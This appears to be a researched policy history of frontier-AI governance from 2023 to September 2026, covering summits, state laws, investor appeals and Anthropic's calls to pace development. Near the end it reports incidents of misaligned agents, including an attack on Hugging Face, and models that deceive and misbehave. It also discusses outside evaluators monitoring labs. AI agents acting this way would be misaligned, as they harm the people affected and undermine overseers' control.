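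The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether on purpose or by accident, and listed loss of control among their concerns. They promised to study the risks together and to meet again. The declaration was only a step 3 result, but China and the United States had agreed to the same description of the danger. Governments also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio.

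On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, and eight companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute for this purpose, and the United States announced its own. Neither institute could block a release or demand access to a model. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading companies had not yet given the British institute pre-release access, and Clark told the outlet that such testing was a nice idea but hard to carry out. Anthropic submitted a model that June, and in August both Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the American institute. The institutes had staff and budgets, but their access to models depended on voluntary commitments, so they belong at step 3.

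At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the most demanding promise of the period. They included the large American developers, Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France, Samsung and Musk's xAI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in early 2025, defining the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

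This was in effect a conditional version of the pause that the letter's signers had wanted, with each company deciding for itself when the condition applied. The mechanism came largely from the companies. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023 and OpenAI had followed in December, so their influence on the wording is easy to trace. For those two, the Seoul commitments were mostly a promise to continue policies they had already chosen, and the commitments mattered more for companies that had no such policy. They were again a step 3 result. China's government, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul.

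### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made some of these promises compulsory. It applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers and allowed the state attorney general to sue developers who broke the rules.

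Much of the bill resembled what Altman had asked the Senate for, including a threshold, safety standards and outside audits, though it did not require a license. OpenAI opposed it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should set the rules for frontier AI. Altman had always spoken of national and international regulation, so opposing a state bill was not a plain reversal. But Congress was not close to passing anything similar, so in practice waiting for a federal law meant leaving frontier AI without such rules.

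Anthropic first said it would support the bill only with changes. It objected to a proposed new state agency and to penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, removing the agency and narrowing the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then stopped short of a full endorsement, telling Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

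Musk supported the bill more clearly. He wrote that it was a tough call but that California "should probably pass" the bill, which would have covered the largest models of xAI and its competitors. He came closest to backing a specific law without conditions among the prominent signers of the 2023 appeals who now ran a frontier company.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill throughout. Its lawyers and partners argued that startups build on large open models, and that developers might stop releasing these models if they could be liable for what others did with them. The firm owned shares in many such startups, and in Mistral, which released open models. It had never asked for rules of this kind, so its opposition was consistent with its earlier position. Marc Andreessen, one of its founders, had published a manifesto against slowing AI the week before he attended Schumer's second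 forum.

The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it should have considered whether a model was used in risky settings or for critical decisions. These objections imply that the bill was too narrow, while most of the companies had complained that it was too burdensome. Newsom had sounded more like the companies two weeks earlier, when he told a technology conference that he worried about a "chilling effect," especially on open-source developers. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

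SB 1047 therefore stayed at step 2; Newsom's signature would have moved it to step 4. A legislative majority, Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill, but its opponents needed to persuade only Newsom. He asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a disclosure law that does not require developers to hire an auditor.

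## Investors divided as governments turned to competition, 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so companies no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs and safety tests. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), whose stated purpose was to maintain American leadership in AI and keep the technology free of "engineered social agendas." Trump also told his advisers to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

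Some investors had campaigned for this change, and a few went to work for the administration. Others spent the year asking for regulation or for talks with China.

### From safety to winning

In February 2025 France hosted the third of the summits that had begun at Bletchley Park, dropping "safety" from the title and calling it the AI Action Summit. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. France also announced more than €109 billion in promised investment.

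The British and American governments refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the British government had concerns about national security and "global governance." Its officials complained that the text was too vague on both. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety," according to a transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The declaration was voluntary, step 3 on the five-step scale, and contained much less about catastrophic risks than the one governments had signed at Bletchley.

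Business reactions were mixed. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Richards (2025) called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and noted that Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Vance also argued in Paris that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would protect the public or the company. Altman and others had made such requests in 2023. The requests had made regulation politically safer under Biden, but by 2025 the Trump administration could cite them as a reason for suspicion.

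The White House set out its own program on July 23 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan contains more than 90 federal policy actions. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, officials released it at an event hosted by the *All-In* podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, which connects technology investors with politicians. One of the podcast's hosts, the venture capitalist David Sacks, was by then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

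The plan first recommends that agencies repeal rules that hinder AI, reconsider the previous administration's consumer-protection investigations and take a state's AI laws into account when awarding some federal money. It also calls for the government to encourage open models, retrain workers and help industry adopt AI faster. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in a database of AI policies, acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research program on understanding and controlling AI systems, and regular meetings on how to test them. Safety research therefore remained part of federal policy, mainly as a way to make AI dependable enough for defense and other high-stakes work. The plan does not propose licensing, mandatory tests or joint limits with China on frontier AI.

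### The investors who welcomed the change

Sacks gave the administration's reasoning in a statement quoted in Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. He said AI could "alter the balance of power in the world," so the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. In October he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state bills that he thought would hurt startups.

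Sacks sold some holdings when he joined the government, but ethics waivers let him keep others. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in at least 449 companies with some connection to AI. He denied any conflict of interest. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was the senior White House policy adviser on AI. Britain had also put two investors, Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford, in charge of AI policy in 2023, but they had joined the government to work on safety.

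In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen argued that a machine was no more likely to develop a will of its own than a toaster, and that many of the executives who asked for regulation wanted protection from competitors. He thought the greatest danger was that China would dominate AI. By his account, Biden administration officials told him in 2024 that a few large companies would control AI under close government supervision and that he should not bother funding startups. Such a policy would have cost his firm a great deal, because its business depends on funding startups.

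Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, welcomed lighter regulation but opposed cutting China off from American chips. He called export controls a failure because Nvidia had lost much of its Chinese market and Chinese companies had been encouraged to develop replacements. He wanted the whole world to build on American technology, which would mean buying Nvidia's chips.

Huang's lobbying was one of the year's clearest cases of an executive changing AI policy. In April the government required licenses for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licenses. Trump said afterward that he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and that Huang had talked him down to 15. The evidence of influence is stronger here than for any of the year's appeals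 for international cooperation, because Huang's request was specific, the announcement came soon after the meeting, and Trump, who made the decision, described the bargaining himself.

The case that investors caused the broader change in policy is weaker. The Republican platform promised in early July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, before Andreessen endorsed Trump later that month and well before Trump appointed Sacks. On the day of the inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-priced model that rivaled some of the best American ones, which made a race with China seem much more plausible. Investors probably had more effect on the details of the Action Plan, such as its support for open models, than on the decision to stop treating safety as the main problem.

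Altman also changed his position. In May 2023 he had proposed an agency to license powerful models. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the administration to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That May, Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

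### Paul Tudor Jones's warning

Paul Tudor Jones made that year's best-known plea by a financier for AI regulation. He runs a $16 billion hedge fund that bets on broad movements in markets, and became famous for profiting from the 1987 stock market crash. He had no obvious special stake in frontier AI.

On May 6, 2025, Jones told CNBC about a small technology conference he had recently attended. After a panel of four leading AI developers, participants moved to one side of the room or the other to show whether they agreed that there was a 10 percent chance "in the next 20 years that AI will kill 50% of humanity." Jones said that "the vast majority of the room moved to disagree side," according to the partial transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*. Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* (2025) omitted this majority but included his statement that all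 four developers agreed.

Somebody chose the round figure of 10 percent to start a discussion, and four people whom Jones did not name accepted it. Those who disagreed may have thought the risk was far lower, or even higher. The developers presumably knew more about the technology than most people in the room, and it is alarming if they were serious, but an exercise like this cannot show that the chance is 10 percent rather than 1 percent. The figure was neither a survey result nor Jones's own estimate, though some headlines presented it as his forecast.

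He said he was "not a tech expert" but had spent his life managing risk, and he was struck that the people building AI were calling it dangerous while nobody acted. He wanted Trump to "get in the game and regulate this," and expected artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to arrive while Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were in power. He said language models had been in public use for about 30 months, while an earlier generation had taken only 18 months to set up the Atomic Energy Commission.

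That comparison fits national control better than cooperation. The commission, a US agency, took over a weapons program that the government already owned. Its international counterpart, the Baruch Plan, failed.

In June Jones told Bloomberg TV that he feared "a Libertarian bent" in the administration would get in the way of regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division* (2025). Two weeks later he published a fuller argument. Jones (2025), in *I've Spent My Life Measuring Risk*, repeated that four top developers had accepted the 10 percent figure, again without mentioning that most of the room had not. He asked the government for four things:

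1. Congress should drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
2. It should require watermarks on everything AI generates, and make AI fraud and intent to harm crimes.
3. A bipartisan commission should work out how to share the gains from higher productivity.
4. The United States should open talks with China on shared safety protocols.

The last request is the only one about international cooperation. Jones thought terrorists and other groups were much more likely than the Chinese government to use AI against humanity, because no national leader would want that legacy. He put the odds at "5% China and 95% others" but gave no basis for the percentages. If he was roughly right, both governments would have reason to keep dangerous capabilities away from the same groups.

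American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but had not held a second round by the time Jones wrote his essay. The Action Plan appeared a month later and proposed no such talks. Congress did drop the moratorium, but for reasons that had little to do with him. Otherwise, his warning mainly got press attention (step 1).

### Other financiers and executives

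Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, also publicly expressed concern about AI, mostly about its effect on inequality. He expected a small share of the population to collect most of the gains and thought governments would need some way to redistribute them. His position overlaps with Jones's third request more than his fourth.

Eric Schmidt was more concerned with war. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They opposed a government crash program to build superintelligence, arguing that China would try to stop it. A country that seemed close to permanent dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by attacking its data centers. They thought this threat could keep the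 great powers from racing too hard, a little as nuclear deterrence does. They also wanted countries to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

The proposal relied on deterrence, which needs no treaty, so it required much less of rival governments than an inspection agency would. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Schmidt went further, saying the United States and China should work together to keep AI under human control. But he had also led the federal commission whose call for more AI spending reached Schumer's Senate plan, and he invested in AI and defense companies. Wang had bought a newspaper advertisement in January telling Trump that America "must win the AI war."

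Chinese executives made few comparable appeals to governments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, promised to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. The pledge resembled the one companies had made in Seoul, but an industry alliance with close government ties organized it, so it is weak evidence that businesspeople influenced the state. Statements of commercial ambition were easier to find. In September 2025, for example, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's long-term goal.

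### What shareholders voted on

Institutional investors such as pension funds could also press companies directly by voting on resolutions at annual meetings. The AI resolutions with the most support came in 2024. The AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed. The resolution received 37.5 percent of the vote at Apple, with support from Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British asset manager Legal & General, and 43.3 percent at Netflix. A resolution for Amazon to create a board committee on AI received only about 10 percent that May, and one for Microsoft to report on where it got its AI training data received about 36 percent in December.

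These votes are large for resolutions that management opposed, and a company may respond to a big minority even though such votes are usually advisory. But the four resolutions dealt with jobs, data, ethics and oversight, which affect a company's legal and reputational risks more directly than a global catastrophe that would hurt every investment. None asked a company to slow down or support an international agreement.

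Shareholders also had little influence over the most important AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in 2025, so pension funds could not bring resolutions at an annual meeting. At Meta and Alphabet, founders held special shares that gave them most of the votes. Resolutions about AI-generated misinformation at the two companies in 2024 received less than a fifth of the votes, although support among outside shareholders was much higher.

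### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, went further than the institute's 2023 pause letter. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

The two most prominent business signers were Richard Branson, co-founder of the Virgin Group, and Steve Wozniak of Apple, who had also signed the pause letter. Neither ran an AI company. Other signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported more than 1,000 signers at launch. The total soon passed 50,000, according to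 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a separate petition.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they did not sign this one, which would have stopped their companies from building what some of them openly said they wanted to build. Musk had signed the pause letter but did not sign this statement, and by then his own company was competing at the frontier.

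The statement did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to verify compliance. It also did not define "broad scientific consensus," and scientists disagree about whether superintelligence is close. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is milder than the word "prohibition" suggests, and the difference would matter to anyone drafting a law.

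In a poll of American adults that the institute released alongside the statement, 64 percent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation of advanced AI. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as concluding that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The poll does not support his conclusion, because people who did not choose the status quo may have been unsure or wanted only modest rules.

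No government adopted a prohibition in the following months, so the statement stayed at step 1. The mix of signers was probably its most useful feature for later campaigns. Bannon's signature showed that part of Trump's coalition distrusted the AI companies, and Congress had seen evidence of that distrust a few months earlier.

### The states keep their laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by one vote, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to pass it. They argued that companies could not cope with fifty different sets of rules. Amodei and Jones opposed the moratorium. In The New York Times, Amodei called it too blunt when there was no federal standard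 to replace state law.

Senate supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, then tried to save it by shortening it to five years and exempting some laws. The compromise failed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated it, withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Senators were less united than the margin suggests, since many who had backed some version of the moratorium voted with the majority once they saw it would fail. Amodei and Jones probably made little difference to the outcome. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and many child safety groups had campaigned against the clause, and Blackburn was worried about protections for children and for musicians in her state. The richer side lost, and the winners were defending existing policy, as Baumgartner and colleagues would have expected.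 In December, Trump issued an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and consider withholding some federal money.

In the meantime, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

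Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, days before the legislature's final vote. Newsom could now cite a frontier company's support, which SB 1047's supporters had mostly lacked. OpenAI and Meta did not fight the bill as hard as companies had fought its predecessor, although OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Andreessen Horowitz and several industry associations objected to it. The bill's main features came largely from Senator Wiener and the expert group that Newsom had appointed after his veto. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it gave up little by supporting the law, but its endorsement may have made it easier for Newsom to sign.

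New York followed with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June. That version barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with provisions close to California's. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. A new state office would oversee developers, who would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result, while a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz targeted Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors.

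Both laws are step 4 results. Business influence shows most clearly in what their final texts leave out, much as Culpepper's work on quiet politics would suggest. The companies could not keep the two states from regulating frontier AI, but the rules that survived mostly require disclosure and reporting, much of which the largest developers had already promised voluntarily.

### The UN panel and China's organization

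The UN General Assembly agreed without a vote in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and publish assessments of the evidence on non-military AI, but they cannot recommend particular policies. Governments had promised both the panel and the dialogue in 2024, after a report by the secretary-general's advisory group. James Manyika of Google co-chaired that group, and its members included OpenAI and Microsoft executives as well as officials and academics from around the world. Businesspeople therefore helped shape the proposal but were not solely responsible for its adoption.

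The American government soon turned against the effort. In September a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI," although the panel has no power to control AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel and the dialogue are step 2 results because they give AI a regular place on the UN agenda but create no duties for companies.

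In July 2025, three days after Trump released his Action Plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference where Schmidt also spoke. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. The United States did not sign. The organization is based in Shanghai and is not part of the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), though Guterres attended the signing. He said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global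 intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The founding agreement commits the organization to making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but its practical work is mostly about access to the technology. Xi presented it as an answer to poorer countries in the Global South that worry about being left behind, and at the same conference he promised 5,000 AI training places over five years. Nothing announced so far would limit how fast China or anyone else develops frontier models. Chinese companies could gain customers in member countries, as American ones could under Altman's proposed forum, but the Chinese government started the initiative, and there is little sign that executives asked for it.

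On November 6, 2026, China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The number of founding members had grown to 38 by then, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement could become a step 5 result as other members ratify it, but a modest one, because members would mainly be promising to cooperate. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was still working to get the organization running and hoped more countries would join, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

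## The calls to slow AI development, January to September 2026

At the start of 2026, Amodei thought nobody could slow AI down very much. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed with him. In between, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible, and a researcher left Anthropic with a warning that reached a very large audience.

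### From a warning to mandatory tests

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, on January 26. The essay repeatedly referred to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," meaning millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working together at machine speed. According to Quartz, Amodei thought it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions were mature enough for such power, and described the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found Amodei's remedies more valuable than his warnings.

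He nevertheless rejected a slowdown. He wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that someone would always follow it. He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them.

By early June, Anthropic was more open to a global slowdown. In a report on the risk of losing control of AI, the company wrote that one "could be a good thing," according to Washinmura's *Anthropic Calls for Global Pause on Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026), which summarized an AFP story. The headline is stronger than what Anthropic wrote. The company warned that if it paused alone, its competitors would speed up. It thought a pause would work only if several large developers, particularly in the United States and China,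 stopped at the same time under rules that others could verify.

According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's evidence included an increase in the length of tasks that AI models could reliably handle, from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours by the time of the report. Anthropic wanted leading laboratories to have a way to slow or pause the training of new models, to give researchers time to make them safe.

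That month Amodei also set out what he wanted the US government to do on its own. Anthropic had previously supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that these had been the right laws for a period when nobody knew exactly which dangers to test for. He thought that period had ended with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills.

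Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model built with more than a certain amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three grow faster. The body could be a government agency or a private organization authorized and inspected by the government. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

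Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favoritism. These precautions are sensible because a government that can block a product can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. He expected that much stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

These requests went well beyond Amodei's position in 2024, when he gave California's SB 1047 only hesitant support. They also conflicted with Altman's 2025 Senate testimony against requiring government approval before a release. But mandatory tests would not necessarily slow the industry. A company whose models kept passing could improve them as fast as it liked, and release controls might not cover models it used only for its own research.

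### Two statements in July

On July 13 a group of economists published *We Must Act Now*, a short letter about AI's effects on the economy. The organizers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The letter asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of very powerful AI and to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people and benefits society (MIT Stone Center, 2026).

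The letter had more than 200 signers at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signers included three well-known investors: Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early backer of OpenAI; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; and Eric Schmidt. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, also counted nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, these employees included Jack Clark and OpenAI's Sarah Friar.

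The signers did not ask for a slowdown, a treaty or any particular law, which made the letter easy to sign for people who disagree about most economic policy, such as the left-leaning Paul Krugman and the libertarian Tyler Cowen. The signers' main worry was large-scale job loss, though they did not claim to know what would happen. "We are driving in the fog," Cunningham said in a press release from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The letter is evidence that investors wanted governments to prepare for AI, but it does not show that they wanted governments to restrain it.

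Two weeks later, on July 28, employees of the AI companies published a more specific request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. The page lists 1,171 signers. Clark's higher count, about 1,337, probably includes people who signed later.

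They argued that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeeded, AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Society might then need to slow development to gain time, but no company or country wanted to do so alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together.

Many of the signers were very senior, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Amodei was the only chief executive among the first 20 people listed. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that such agreement among staff of different companies was "striking."

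Some signers wanted to go further than the statement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an attached comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Both were speaking for themselves, not their employers.

Critics accused the signers of seeking regulatory capture, showing off their virtue and being naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief. They also objected that the industry could slow down on its own, a point Bengio later put to the Security Council. The objection is a fair criticism of Amodei, but most signers could not set their company's pace.

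The newsletter also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies, though neither endorsement created the tools. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thought key groups might not take up the idea until the American or Chinese government made pacing a priority, or at least a possibility. On that view, the employees had asked the right people, but the success of their request depended almost entirely on the response.

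### A resignation and an investor's warning

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after three years. In a series of posts, he accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), he wrote that the people building these systems believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts. Social media sites usually count views rather than people, so the audience was probably smaller, but still huge for a little-known researcher.

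Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the exchange. Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, a longer period than the one Coxon had mentioned. A company would normally be expected to dispute such an accusation, but one of Anthropic's senior researchers had confirmed it.

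On September 11, Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, gave a similar warning on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast. He was one of the first investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026).

Jensen compared the moment to February 2020, when the coronavirus was spreading but most governments had not yet reacted. He said history suggested that people would do nothing about AI until it started killing people. He was certain they would have to confront the problem eventually, and thought it would obviously be better to start sooner. The fullest account of these remarks is *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

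He also thought AI could wipe out humanity. He argued that if people can build something more intelligent than themselves that has goals of its own, "the rest follows logically" (McIntyre, 2026, *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People*). The argument depends on this condition, and researchers dispute whether AI will pursue goals of its own. The pandemic comparison is about how slowly people respond to danger, so it cannot show how large this danger is.

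Unlike Paul Tudor Jones in 2025, Jensen had money in the companies he was warning about, and Bridgewater uses AI heavily, so a slowdown could cost him money. He said the American government might need to slow AI down to put guardrails in place, and that China might do something similar to protect its government and its people. He was describing two countries acting separately for their own reasons, which would require much less trust than a treaty.

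### Amodei's plan of September 12

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He wrote that he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI doing more of the work of building its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage once they became more capable. He asked every frontier company to act as though the incident had been its own, and acknowledged similar but milder incidents at Anthropic.

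Amodei also said he had not supported the pause that others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thought that even one or two extra years of research, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

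This argument could also justify waiting another year, because next year's models will probably be even more informative. Amodei's case for slowing down now therefore depends on his belief that critical capabilities are close. It also depends on companies spending the extra time on safety, which is why he strongly emphasized letting outsiders watch them.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access to its work. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Tests before release would miss a powerful model that a company kept for its own research, which is where self-improving AI would first appear. Without these evaluators, rivals would have little reason to believe that a company had slowed down.

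Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out an important difference in enforcement power. Dave Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic or halt its training. Its staff could publicize misconduct, which might hurt a company that sells itself as careful, but an evaluator who needs a company's permission to be there has less freedom than a regulator. Amodei partly addressed the problem by calling on governments to require other companies to accept evaluators too.

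**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wanted a waiver from American antitrust law.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to part of the plan. American courts are hostile to agreements in which competitors limit what they produce, even if the competitors have a good motive. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to forbid competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe work. A court could view an agreement among AI companies to delay better models in much the same way. Sharing methods for testing models would be far less likely to cause legal problems.

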